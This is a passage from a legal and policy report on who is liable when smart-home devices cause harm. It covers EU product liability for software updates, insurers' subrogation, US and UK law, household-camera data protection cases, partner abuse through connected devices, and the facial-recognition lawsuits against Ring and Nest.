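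Under Article 9, once the family has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The family could ask for the update's test records and for complaints from other homes. The manufacturer may have to compile material into a new document that a non-expert can follow, and the court can restrict who sees any trade secrets. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a party to create new documents, while Finland's only lets them control how a party presents existing evidence.

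This right applies only in a court case for compensation under the Directive. It would not help the misidentified courier, who wants to see the records but has no injury or damaged property to claim for.

Article 10 then allows the court to presume some of what the family cannot show. It must presume that the control was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
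- The control breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

The last rule should apply to a heating control that turns itself off in a frost, although the manufacturer may reply that the boiler broke down or that someone chose the wrong setting. The Cyber Resilience Act will make the rule on safety requirements more useful from December 2027. Proving that the device had a shared password would not help the Munich family, because the password had nothing to do with the update, but it would help a family whose heating an intruder had switched off.

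If the heating control was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. Burst pipes, for example, are a typical result of losing the heating in freezing weather.

The remaining presumption covers cases where the evidence is available but too hard to interpret. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They don't have to explain how an AI model works, or even why its workings make their case difficult. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this test, which might conflict with the Directive's aim of uniform rules.

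The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Logs showing that the boiler had lost its gas supply an hour before the update would probably defeat the claim.

Later claimants may find it easier to prove their case. A court can find a product defective without examining it if another from the same production series has already been proven defective, and thousands of homes may have received the same update. Countries must also publish their higher courts' final judgments, and the European Commission will collect them in a public database.

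### Updates, defences and deadlines

Under the 1985 law, the manufacturer would have had a good defence against the family's claim, because the control worked when it was sold and the defect came later. Article 11 generally keeps that defence but removes it when the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service within the manufacturer's control. It also removes the defence when the manufacturer fails to supply an update needed for safety.

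That last rule could still apply after the support period ends. Suppose the manufacturer promises security updates until 2032, and in 2034 an intruder uses a newly discovered flaw to switch off the heating. The European Parliament and Council state that the Directive creates no duty to provide updates. But the Directive also treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. The family could therefore argue that the missing update made the control defective. The manufacturer would answer that nobody is entitled to expect fixes after a date printed on the box. The Directive does not resolve this dispute, which affects a great deal of old equipment.

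A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. The defence would fail in the Munich case because an ordinary test would have shown the heating going off. It could matter more for an AI model that fails in a way no researcher had seen before. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries, including Germany, that have chosen to keep the defence, but Finland does not allow it.

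Carelessness by the family can reduce the payment. If they had ignored a clear frost alert from the app, a court might cut their compensation by a quarter, leaving €13,950. Failing to install a safety update supplied by the manufacturer can also reduce an owner's compensation. But under Article 13, carelessness or wrongdoing by an outsider, such as a hacker who exploits a defect, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. The manufacturer also cannot limit its liability in the terms of use.

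The family has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the date their control entered the EU market, or within 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. The control entered the market in February 2027, so if its update had burst the pipes in January 2037, they would have had about a month to sue. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, unlike an ordinary update.

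### The home insurer pays first

Most families would call their insurer before a lawyer. If the Munich family's policy covers burst pipes with a €500 excess, the insurer pays them €17,500 and takes over their right to claim that amount from the manufacturer (subrogation). Article 5 of the Directive expressly allows this, even though the insurer is a company. The family can still claim the other €1,100, which covers the excess and the cost of recovering the photos.

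Few people would go to court over €1,100, but an insurer may well do so over €17,500, especially if the same fault has flooded other customers' homes. Forty such claims come to €700,000. An insurer also employs engineers and can notice that homes with one brand of heating control keep having burst pipes. Spreading a loss removes the reason to prevent it, and subrogation restores that reason because the insurer's claim moves the cost to the company that could have tested the update.

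An insurer that pays for damage caused by a device may be unable to recover the money from the online marketplace where the device was bought. A headlamp bought through Amazon's marketplace caused a house fire in Maryland. Erie Insurance paid the owners more than $300,000, then sued Amazon. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), a US federal appeals court held that Amazon was not the seller under Maryland law because it had never owned the headlamp.

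Insurance also leaves gaps. Tenants often have no policy for their belongings, and insurers may pay less if they think a household left an empty home unheated in winter. An owner should keep the failed device as evidence and check with the insurer before accepting money from the manufacturer. Manufacturers can also have gaps in their insurance, and Reed Smith advises them to check whether their product liability, cyber and technology policies cover the new kinds of claim, including those for lost data.

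### The same flood in the United States

Product liability in the US is mostly governed by state law, and states differ on whether software is a product. An influential summary of the law, published by the American Law Institute in 1998, defines products mainly as tangible goods. A heating control clearly qualifies, and courts would usually treat its built-in software as part of it. It is less certain whether an app or cloud service qualifies. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm used in bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of a chatbot app, rather than the ideas it expressed.

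In the US, strict liability normally requires that the product was already defective when it left the seller. A family whose pipes froze after a later update might therefore have to argue that the update was itself a defective product, or that the manufacturer was negligent in releasing it.

The economic loss rule further limits what they could recover. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a buyer cannot use product liability law to recover for a product that damages only itself. It was a shipping case, but most states follow its reasoning in some form. They could recover for the water damage to the house because the house is property other than the product itself. Recovery for the photos is harder to predict because courts disagree about whether data is property that can suffer physical damage.

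Many families would never reach a court because device makers often require customers to settle disputes in private arbitration and to give up class actions. The Supreme Court largely upheld such terms in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Nest's terms contained such a clause in January 2016, when a faulty update drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats and left homes without heating. An insurer that takes over a customer's claim will usually be bound by such terms too.

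These clauses have weaknesses. In 2021 a federal appeals court refused to send children's claims over Alexa recordings to arbitration, because the children had never agreed to Amazon's terms. Guests and neighbours could make the same argument. Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement the same year, after lawyers filed more than 75,000 individual demands for Echo users and Amazon faced a fee for each one.

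The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make federal law more like the EU's. It would treat AI systems as products, allow injured people and public officials to sue the developers, and restrict contract terms that waive those rights. It would help the family only if the heating control's software counted as an AI system, so state law might still govern a coding error in an ordinary timer.

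### Britain still has the older rules

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based on the 1985 European law that the EU is now replacing. It covers damage of more than £275 to private property, but it was written for goods, and it is doubtful whether it covers software supplied on its own. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. That defence could defeat a claim by a family in Liverpool whose heating failed after an update. The family would then have to show negligence or look for a claim in contract.

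In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a review of whether the Act still suits digital products and AI. Any change would need legislation. Parts of EU product law still apply in Northern Ireland, and CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026) notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the new Directive. A family in Belfast may therefore be able to claim for harm caused by an update to a heating control when a family in Liverpool could not.

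### Strangers attacked through hacked devices

The owner of a defective device can at least identify the manufacturer and has a law to use against it. People attacked through somebody else's camera are much worse off. In *Smart Device Manufacturer Liability and Redress for Third-Party Cyberattack Victims*, Nash (2023) asks whether such victims could sue the manufacturer for negligence in the UK or Ireland. He considers it unreasonable that they have no clear remedy, because most such attacks exploit a publicly known flaw that the manufacturer has not fixed.

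Nash sees a "narrow pathway" to a duty of care for manufacturers. They would be responsible only for flaws already listed in public databases, which security professionals know about or ought to, and only if the attacker entered the device directly. If the attacker tricked the owner into running malicious code, Nash thinks the owner's act would break the chain between the manufacturer's failure and the harm.

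This pathway is narrow partly because English courts seldom hold someone liable in negligence for failing to protect a stranger from a criminal. They make exceptions for people who create a danger or control its source. A useful comparison is *University College Cork v Electricity Supply Board* (2020), in which the Irish Supreme Court held that a dam operator owed a duty to those downstream to use its control over the river to reduce flooding. A manufacturer that alone can update a million cameras has similar control. However, it could argue that the dam operator was managing a river, whereas it is being asked to guard against someone else's crime.

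Even a victim who established a duty of care would struggle to get compensation. The usual attack takes a website offline, often for only a few minutes, and its owner loses sales. English law rarely compensates purely financial loss caused by carelessness. The Product Liability Directive does not help, because it excludes claims by companies and claims for purely financial loss.

Causation can also be hard to prove. Suppose 20,000 hacked devices, 2,000 from each of ten manufacturers, took a shop's website offline and cost the shop €50,000. Each device's share of the loss is €2.50. Any one manufacturer could argue, probably correctly, that the attack would have succeeded without its 2,000 devices. Courts sometimes relax the rules on causation when several wrongdoers each contribute to a harm, but the shop would first have to find out whose devices were involved.

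The law offers very little to the websites that botnets regularly attack, but a claim for physical harm would be easier. Researchers have shown that an attacker can use one hacked device to make another behave dangerously, for example in a way that triggers someone's epilepsy, although Nash knew of no real attack of this kind in 2023. A person injured in this way could claim under the Directive even if they had bought neither device, and the hacker's involvement would not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

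### The dispute over the AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the Product Liability Directive. It would have covered claims based on fault, including those for harms that product liability leaves out. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive.

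The argument returned to the European Parliament in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that it divided the parties that support the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. She said when a phone charger explodes in someone's home, people call it junk and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act and did not need more regulation.

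Neither argument quite addresses the gap. The Product Liability Directive covers exploding chargers, and from 9 December it treats AI software the same way. Van Sparrentak's demand is therefore already largely met if an AI heating control burns down a house. Kokalari's answer also falls short. The AI Act sets rules for how companies build and supervise certain systems and allows authorities to fine them, but it contains no general right to compensation, and parts of it are not yet in force.

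The people who lost most from the withdrawal are those with neither an injury nor damaged property, such as a tenant whom an AI system wrongly rejects or a courier it misidentifies. They can still sue under national law or the GDPR, but without the Product Liability Directive's presumptions. Opponents of the proposal reasonably argue that a third set of liability rules would add legal costs, particularly for small firms, before anyone knows how well the new Directive works. Supporters can answer that claims for injury or property damage under the Directive will not show whether people can prove discrimination by an AI system.

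Reviving the 2022 text would also have achieved less than either side implied, because it would have made fault and causation easier to prove without creating a new right to compensation. The courier would still have needed a national law that treated the false match as a wrong, and could have obtained the disclosure order only if the system counted as high-risk under the AI Act.

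## When is the person who installed the device responsible?

Manufacturers are often abroad and hard to sue, but the person who put up a camera usually lives with or next door to the person it records. Whether the installer has duties under data protection law depends mainly on the household exemption, which excludes purely personal or household activity from that law.

### Where the household exemption ends

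An early version of the exemption for private records appeared in Sweden in 1982, when the government thought it impossible to regulate every private note, letter and list of phone numbers. Chen, Edwards and colleagues explain in *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes?* that official documents give three reasons for exempting such records. Applying the law to a private address book would be unfair to its owner, would do little for anyone's privacy and could force the owner to disclose intimate papers. These reasons apply poorly to a doorbell camera, which may film strangers all day. A courier who obtains a clip of their own visit learns almost nothing about the household.

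EU legislators disagreed about how far the exemption should reach. *Home is where the heart is* (2023) says the reasons for the exemption's final wording are unclear, and that the EU's Court of Justice later interpreted it very narrowly.

The leading case is *Ryneš* (2014). František Ryneš, a Czech householder, installed a camera after strangers had attacked his family several times. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. In October 2007, someone broke one of his windows with a catapult. Ryneš gave the recording to the police, who used it to identify two suspects. One suspect complained to the Czech data protection office, which fined Ryneš, partly for recording the man on the footpath without his consent.

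The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014) that the exemption did not protect Ryneš. Using a camera that covers even part of a public space is not a purely household activity, because the camera points outwards from the user's private setting. Ryneš's wish to protect his family did not bring him within the exemption, but it was relevant to whether the recording was lawful, because the law allows people to process data without consent when they need to for a legitimate interest that the other person's rights do not outweigh. The ruling therefore brought many home cameras under data protection law without banning them.

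Woods (2014), in *Bringing data protection home*, suggested that the reasoning could extend beyond fixed cameras to other devices private individuals use to record in public. Urquhart and Chen also discuss a 2019 case in which the Court applied the law to cameras in the shared parts of a block of flats. The Court told controllers to consider less intrusive options, such as recording only at night or obscuring areas they did not need to watch.

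Most video doorbells face a street or a shared hallway, so their owners probably fall outside the exemption. These owners need a good reason to record, should tell people about the camera and must normally respond within a month if a passer-by asks for a copy of footage of themselves. A camera that films only the living room is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues noted in 2020 that the Court had not ruled on such a camera, but had never accepted a claim to the exemption.

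### A dispute between neighbours

An English judge applied these rules to Ring cameras in *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a case in the County Court at Oxford. Mary Fairhurst and Jon Woodard were neighbours in Thame, Oxfordshire. Woodard had a Ring doorbell and two Ring cameras, one on his shed overlooking a shared car park and one on the end wall of another neighbour's house. The camera on the wall pointed down a driveway at Fairhurst's side gate, her parking spaces and part of her garden.

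The dispute grew in April 2019, days after thieves stole the shed camera. Woodard told Fairhurst that the driveway camera was a dummy. He also sent her pictures of herself beside his car, said they showed suspicious behaviour and told her he had to report them to the police. The judge found that the driveway camera worked, that Woodard knew the person in the pictures was Fairhurst, and that he had not sent them to the police. Fairhurst left her home on 29 April and had not moved back by the trial two years later.

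Judge Melissa Clarke found the doorbell's video lawful because it caught Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked past, and Woodard had a legitimate interest in protecting his home. She found the driveway camera unlawful because it filmed only areas outside his property, and a camera focused on his own parking spaces could have protected his cars.

Sound recording was unlawful on all three devices because it reached much further than the video and Woodard could largely have protected his property without it. A solicitor who gave evidence for Fairhurst had tested a Ring doorbell at his own house by counting aloud as he walked away, and it reliably picked up his words from about 68 feet (21 metres).

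Fairhurst won her claims for harassment and breach of data protection law. The judge left compensation to a later hearing, so this judgment did not award the £100,000 mentioned in press reports. The ruling does not bind other courts, and its rejection of Fairhurst's claim that the filming was a nuisance may be out of date. On that point, the judge had to follow a Court of Appeal decision about people looking into flats from a viewing platform at Tate Modern. The UK Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2023, so a neighbour under constant surveillance now has a better argument that it is a nuisance.

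The finding on sound also shows a gap in how the law divides responsibility. At the time of the dispute, owners could not switch off sound recording on these devices, and a software update added that option only in 2020. Woodard was therefore liable for a feature that Ring had made compulsory, although Ring was not a party to the case. He could have complied only by taking the devices down. After the judgment, according to the Gazette, Amazon urged its customers to respect their neighbours' privacy and obey the law.

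In the US, neighbours have less legal protection, because no general federal data protection law covers private households. Recording sound is again a particular risk for the owner, because the federal Wiretap Act generally prohibits recording a private conversation unless at least one person in it consents, and some states require everyone's consent. An owner whose doorbell records two neighbours talking quietly on their own porch could break those rules, though a conversation that anyone on the pavement can hear may not count as private.

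### When the owner and the manufacturer share control

Woodard's recordings went to Amazon's cloud, which kept them for 30 days. Under the GDPR, he and Ring might have been joint controllers. Two parties can be joint controllers without a contract between them, even if one never sees the data.

Two cases about Facebook show how easily someone can become a joint controller. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook fan page was a joint controller with Facebook, because creating the page allowed Facebook to collect data about visitors. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop became a joint controller by adding a Like button, which made visitors' browsers send data to Facebook. The shop had to tell visitors about this and obtain any necessary consent, even though only Facebook received the data.

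Chen and colleagues see little technical difference between adding that button and switching on a smart-home device that collects data for its manufacturer. On this view, someone with a smart speaker may have to explain it to guests despite knowing very little about what the manufacturer does with the guests' voices. *Between a rock and a hard place* applies the same cases to smart speakers but prefers an interpretation that exempts the owner. A court could also treat the speaker differently from the button, because the clothes shop and Facebook both gained commercially from the button, whereas a family with a speaker isn't usually trying to sell its guests anything.

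Joint controllers may have different shares of responsibility, but the guest can generally claim full compensation from either one, which can then recover the other's share. The household exemption may protect the owner, but it does not protect the manufacturer. However, Urquhart and Chen note that if a host is exempt from telling a guest about the smart thermostat in the spare room, it is unclear whether the manufacturer has to do so instead or whether nobody does.

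Urquhart and Chen also object that households lack the means to do a controller's job, and ask whether people are supposed to audit the quality of their spouse's password. In *It's up to the Consumer to be Smart*, Li, Sun and colleagues analysed 4,957 comments from a large home-automation forum on Reddit. They found that even these enthusiasts, who probably knew more than the average owner, struggled to get accurate information about security and privacy.

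Chen and colleagues add that these legal duties could discourage people from using protective technology. A box that checks the home network for intruders may also record visitors' phones, which could make its owner a joint controller. But this is only a prediction, and few buyers are likely to know about joint control. A stronger objection is that the duties are unfair to owners who do face a complaint.

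One proposal would divide duties according to what each party actually controls. System designers decide how the parts exchange data, device manufacturers decide what to collect, app developers decide how to interpret it, and householders decide which features to use. In the Thame case, this would make Woodard responsible for where he pointed the cameras and Ring responsible for the compulsory sound recording. EU law already allows joint controllers to have different responsibilities, but it gives householders little guidance on what theirs are.

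### Control inside the home

People who live with a device may depend on the person who controls it. Urquhart and Chen review research showing that one member of a household, usually a man, tends to choose the devices, learn how they work and manage everyone else's access. In one study, a husband used a smart lock to monitor when others came and went. Parents can monitor a teenager in the same way. Family accounts from Amazon and Google can also let the main user control what children and other relatives do with a device.

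If the recordings stay within the family, the household exemption may well apply to the person who made them. Data protection law may therefore offer a partner or child little help against that person, although the manufacturer still has its own duties.

Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *Abuse Vectors*, searched for web pages about how abusers use smart devices and identified 32 kinds of device. They divided the abuse into four patterns: hiding a device, getting into one without permission, finding a harmful use for an ordinary feature, and using a device as its manufacturer intended. Web pages cannot show how common each pattern is. The patterns help explain why better security is not enough, since a camera that streams the living room to its account holder is working properly even if he is a violent husband.

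For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (2023), Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues interviewed 20 people with firsthand or secondhand experience of partner abuse through connected devices. Abusers had used thermostats, hidden cameras and GPS trackers to spy on and harass their partners. Victims struggled to identify and stop the abuse because they could often not tell who was controlling the devices, and because couples often shared ownership of them. Someone whose heating keeps changing at night may not know whether a partner is changing it or the thermostat is faulty.

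Abusers often need no technical skill. Whoever set up the account can watch, listen or change the temperature from a phone, and can decide who else may log in. If a couple shares one login, the app may not show which of them opened the camera. The abuse can continue remotely after one of them moves out.

Removing a former partner's access to a device does not always work. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020) cites tests of 19 popular devices, 16 of which did not reliably cut off earlier users even after a password change or an explicit removal. This can happen because an app that is already logged in holds its own digital key, which a new password does not necessarily cancel. Some of those products have probably improved since 2020. Still, when an account holder follows every instruction and the abuser still has access, the manufacturer, not the account holder, is best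 placed to prevent the harm.

### What happens when victims ask for help?

Support workers often struggle with abuse that involves technology, according to research reviewed in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026). Specialist clinics can examine a victim's devices and accounts and help secure them. But many victims cannot reach organised support, because the abuser controls what they do or because they fear stigma, so they turn to friends or the internet.

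Ordinary security advice can be dangerous when the intruder is a violent partner. Changing the password immediately makes sense if a stranger has broken in, but it alerts a partner that the victim has found out, and resetting the device may destroy the evidence. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) examines this kind of problem in online support. A manufacturer's help desk could give the same unsafe advice if it assumes every unwanted login comes from a stranger.

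### Domestic workers and their employers

A nanny works around devices that belong to her employer. He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK for *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*. They recruited through Facebook groups and university mailing lists, and chose people who regularly used or encountered AI devices both in an employer's home and in their own. Participants often found more advanced AI features in their employers' homes, especially in cameras.

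Workers worried about what the AI could infer from their behaviour as well as what it recorded. Data or profiles about them could remain in an employer's system after they left the job. They had more control in their own homes, but were still unsure how long companies kept their data.

He and colleagues treat the agencies that place workers as a threat in their own right. Participants described vague contracts, little training and agencies that sided with employers in disputes. An agency could require the employer to disclose every camera before the worker accepts the job, but it would have a commercial reason not to, since the employer is usually the customer it most wants to keep.

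The sample is small and leaves out workers who have no smart devices of their own. He and colleagues also cite an earlier UK study in which migrant domestic workers gave higher priority to protection from government surveillance and online harassment than to concerns about their employers.

The studies of Jordan by Wael Albayaydh, Ivan Flechais and their colleagues describe a more severe imbalance. The researchers recorded how employers came to defend their cameras as legal, and have called for stronger legal protection for migrant domestic workers. In 2024 Albayaydh and Flechais published work on designing a phone app with people in Jordan to protect bystanders' privacy. An app could make it easier to learn about a camera or object to it, but it cannot protect a worker who needs her employer's approval to change jobs.

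European courts have not clearly settled whether the household exemption covers a household employer's indoor camera. The family is not a business, which favours the exemption. But the GDPR's introductory text limits the exemption to activities with no connection to professional or commercial activity, and supervising an employee is obviously connected to her work. It is safer for employers to assume that the GDPR applies. They should tell the worker where the cameras are and what they detect, keep them out of her bedroom and any bathroom, and delete recordings once they no longer need them.

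### Landlords

A landlord has a much weaker claim to the exemption, because letting a flat is a commercial activity and the tenant's home is not the landlord's household. A camera at the building's entrance may be justified if there have been break-ins, but one inside a tenant's flat almost never is. Some smart-home systems make this kind of intrusion easy. Urquhart and Chen review research in which landlords could read smart-speaker transcripts or watch camera footage remotely.

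Smart locks pose a different problem because a tenant cannot avoid using the front door. New York City's Tenant Data Privacy Act of 2021 requires landlords with keyless entry systems to get tenants' consent and limits the data they may collect. Landlords must generally delete the record of each entry within 90 days, even if another company runs the lock, because the landlord chose the system, not the tenant.

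### Who has which duty?

| Person or company | Main duty | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Abuser | Stop the surveillance, harassment or control | Criminal law and court orders |
| Owner filming beyond the home | Record only what is necessary and tell people about it | Data protection law in the EU and UK |
| Landlord | Respect the tenant's home and justify any monitoring | Data protection, housing and local privacy laws |
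| Employer | Disclose cameras and avoid excessive monitoring | Employment and privacy law; data protection law where the exemption does not apply |
| Manufacturer | Secure accounts and make access controls work | Data protection and product security law |

The abuser is the person most clearly at fault. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 makes harassment a crime and lets the victim sue for anxiety and financial loss. The victim has to show a course of conduct, which means conduct on at least two occasions when one person is the target. The Act applies if the abuser knew or ought to have known that the conduct amounted to harassment. It has exceptions for preventing crime and for reasonable conduct, but Woodard's claim that he was protecting his property did not excuse his treatment of Fairhurst.

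A separate offence covers controlling or coercive behaviour in intimate and family relationships. It carries a maximum sentence of five years and now applies to former partners who live apart. In 2018 an English court jailed Ross Cairns for 11 months for stalking his estranged wife. He had listened to her through a wall-mounted tablet that controlled systems in the home. EU countries have until June 2027 to apply a directive that makes serious forms of repeated digital surveillance a crime.

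Family courts can act more quickly by ordering an abuser to stop harassing someone or to leave the home. But an order to leave does not disconnect the abuser's phone from the living-room camera, so courts and police should also ask about shared accounts when they deal with keys and contact arrangements.

The manufacturer is still responsible for how it designs access. A clear list of everyone who can view a camera would help people notice a forgotten login. Removing someone should cancel all their access, including on apps that are already logged in. A log should show who watched the camera or changed the heating, and when, so that victims have evidence to take to the police or a court.

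The Cyber Resilience Act will cover part of this. It requires devices to prevent unauthorised access, which should count against a device that keeps letting removed users in. The Act also requires devices to record access, but this is less useful in an abusive home, because an abuser who holds the account can turn off the recording or keep the victim from seeing it.

### Could safer designs burden users or expose victims?

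Most households do not contain an abuser, and their members may find access checks annoying, but the burden can be small. Suppose an app asks its owner twice a year to check who has access, and each check takes a minute. If the owner's time is worth 20 cents a minute, the checks cost 40 cents per household per year. If one household in 1,000 finds somebody who should no longer have access, each discovery takes €400 worth of users' time. That seems reasonable if it ends months of spying, but the benefit disappears if people approve the list without reading it. Repairing the removal button takes no time from ordinary users.

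The risk to victims is harder to deal with. An alert telling an abuser "your access has been removed" may provoke an attack. A detailed log can show the abuser that the victim has been checking the settings. The abuser can also use the removal button to lock the victim out. The manufacturer usually cannot tell from an account which person is in danger.

These are good reasons to design the features carefully, but not to leave them out. Looking at the access list should not trigger an alert. Victims should be able to save the log before they change anything, and help-desk staff should ask whether a change could put them in danger. A separate log for each adult would be safer than one that shows everyone's activity to the account holder.

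US phone companies already have to handle a similar problem. Under the Safe Connections Act of 2022, they must separate a victim's line from a plan shared with an abuser within two business days of a valid request. They must also tell the victim when they plan to notify the account holder, which gives the victim time to find somewhere safe. The request must include evidence of abuse, such as a police report or a statement from a support worker. This makes false requests harder but excludes victims who have not yet told anyone.

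A similar rule for home cameras would have to account for the several people who may live with the same device. Transferring the whole account to one of them could expose old recordings or leave another resident without heating controls. It would often be safer to suspend remote viewing first and decide who owns the device later. A physical shutter or microphone switch could give anyone in the room the same protection without a login. It would help a guest or a nanny more than a victim who still lives with an abuser, because the abuser would notice that the picture was gone.

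## Who answers when a device identifies people or judges them wrongly?

A householder can turn a camera away from a neighbour's garden, but the manufacturer decides how it distinguishes faces. If the camera mistakes a courier for someone else or labels a visitor a prowler, the person harmed may only have rung the doorbell.

### From a face to an alert

Face recognition software first finds a face in the video, crops it and straightens it. A neural network then turns the picture into a faceprint, often a list of several hundred numbers. Developers trained the network on many photographs so that it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people.

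The software compares the new faceprint with each one the household has saved and scores their similarity. If the highest score passes a threshold, the account holder gets an alert with a name. Otherwise, the alert reports an unfamiliar person, and the system may keep the faceprint to recognise the visitor next time. The system has to measure everyone's face because it can identify strangers only by comparing faceprints.

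A hypothetical household has saved the faces of 20 friends and relatives. Over a year, those people visit 1,000 times and strangers visit 2,000 times.

| Threshold | Friends' visits the camera fails to recognise | Strangers' visits it labels with a friend's name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.70 | 80 | 2 |

A better model would reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold only reduces one by increasing the other. The right setting depends on what the household does with the result. Parents who want to know that their children are home can tolerate some false matches, whereas a lock that opens for familiar faces needs a high threshold. If the owner has saved a face under the name "parcel thief", a false match could get a courier arrested.

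Saving more faces also makes errors more likely. At the middle setting, the camera mislabels 1% of strangers' visits, or about 0.05% for each saved face. With 50 saved faces, the most Ring allows, the rate would be about 2.5%, or about 50 visits a year.

An average can also hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a group that the model handles badly makes 200 of 2,000 visits by strangers. At the middle setting, the camera mislabels 5.5% of that group's visits and 0.5% of the other 1,800, which gives 11 false matches for the group and nine for all other strangers. The group makes a tenth of the visits but gets more than half of the false matches, and the manufacturer can still advertise that its camera is right 99% of the time with strangers.

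### The suits against Amazon and Google

Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon and Ring in a federal court in Washington state on 1 June 2026. He says he visited friends and relatives whose cameras ran Familiar Faces, Ring's facial recognition feature. His lawyers' *Class Action Complaint* (Hecht Partners, 2026) alleges that Ring made a faceprint of him without his consent and kept it in Amazon's cloud. He wants to represent everyone in the US whose face the feature has processed.

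No state where Sigwalt could easily sue has a law written for his situation, so his lawyers relied on several older ones. They alleged breaches of Virginia's consumer protection and computer crime laws, the use of his likeness for trade, negligence, unjust enrichment and intrusion upon seclusion (roughly, a highly offensive intrusion into someone's private affairs). The $5 million figure in press reports about the lawsuit is only the minimum for bringing such a class action in federal court.

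The lawyers amended the claim within a week, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs file amended US privacy claims over Amazon Ring* (2026). Hagens Berman, a law firm for the plaintiffs, now lists the case as *Ortega v. Amazon.com*. Open Class Actions' *Amazon Ring 'Familiar Faces' Facial Recognition Class Action*, a later summary, includes a claim under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. Moving away from Virginia law made sense because courts there have generally refused to recognise intrusion upon seclusion.

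Google faces similar claims over Familiar Face Detection on its Nest cameras. Eight Virginia residents filed *Fennessy* in California on 29 June, and two California residents followed with *Trevino* on 1 July and *Miller* on 17 July. *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) reports that the *Miller* plaintiff accuses Google of scanning children with no system for excluding them or asking their parents. On 4 September Judge Edward Davila combined the three cases as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*.

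Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026) describes another suit, *Morgan*, filed on 9 July with eight claims. The law firm also points out that Nest cameras use body size and clothing colour to help identify people whose faces are hidden. A law that protects only face measurements might not cover this kind of recognition.

No court has decided whether either feature is lawful. When SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) reviewed the cases in early November, no judge had certified a class action, and Google's response was due on 1 December.

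### Can a passer-by prove that a camera scanned them?

In September, Amazon asked the court to dismiss the Ring case. Kimery (2026), in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, reports two of its arguments: that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that they cannot use general state laws to create biometric claims that legislators did not authorise.

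The first argument relies on a real difficulty. The *Fennessy* plaintiffs admit that they cannot say for certain which cameras scanned them or when, and they blame Google for designing the system that way. Sigwalt's lawyers say Amazon's records can identify the class members. But in its 2025 answers to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Ring said it could not identify every camera that had detected a particular person's face, even if police compelled it to try.

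If Ring's answer is right, the limit protects people from being tracked across a city but also stops them from finding out who scanned them. A court could solve this problem in Sigwalt's case by having Ring check the accounts of the friends he visited. That would not help someone who only walks past strangers' houses, but federal courts still require each plaintiff to show a concrete injury.

Amazon's second argument is strongest on Virginia's data protection law, which Sigwalt's original complaint used to support his consumer protection claim. That law requires consent before a company processes biometric data to identify someone. But it excludes data generated from photographs and video, and it states that it gives individuals no basis for suing under it or any other law. The claims of intrusion and unfair trade practices are broader, so Amazon needs a different answer to them, such as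 that anyone on a pavement expects to be seen. The plaintiffs can reply that people on a pavement don't expect a camera to measure them, store the results and let a stranger add their name.

### The wrong person to ask for consent

Like Ring, Google leaves it to the camera's owner to get consent. On its help page, as quoted by SmarterArticles, Google warns that owners "might need to get consent" for identifying visitors. An owner can ask a babysitter in advance, but cannot ask a courier before the courier arrives. A sign beside the doorbell does little good if the camera scans visitors before they are close enough to read it.

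Getting a faceprint deleted is just as impractical. Senator Markey's office said that, based on Amazon's answers, delivery drivers would have to approach the owners of hundreds or thousands of homes. Amazon says its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day.

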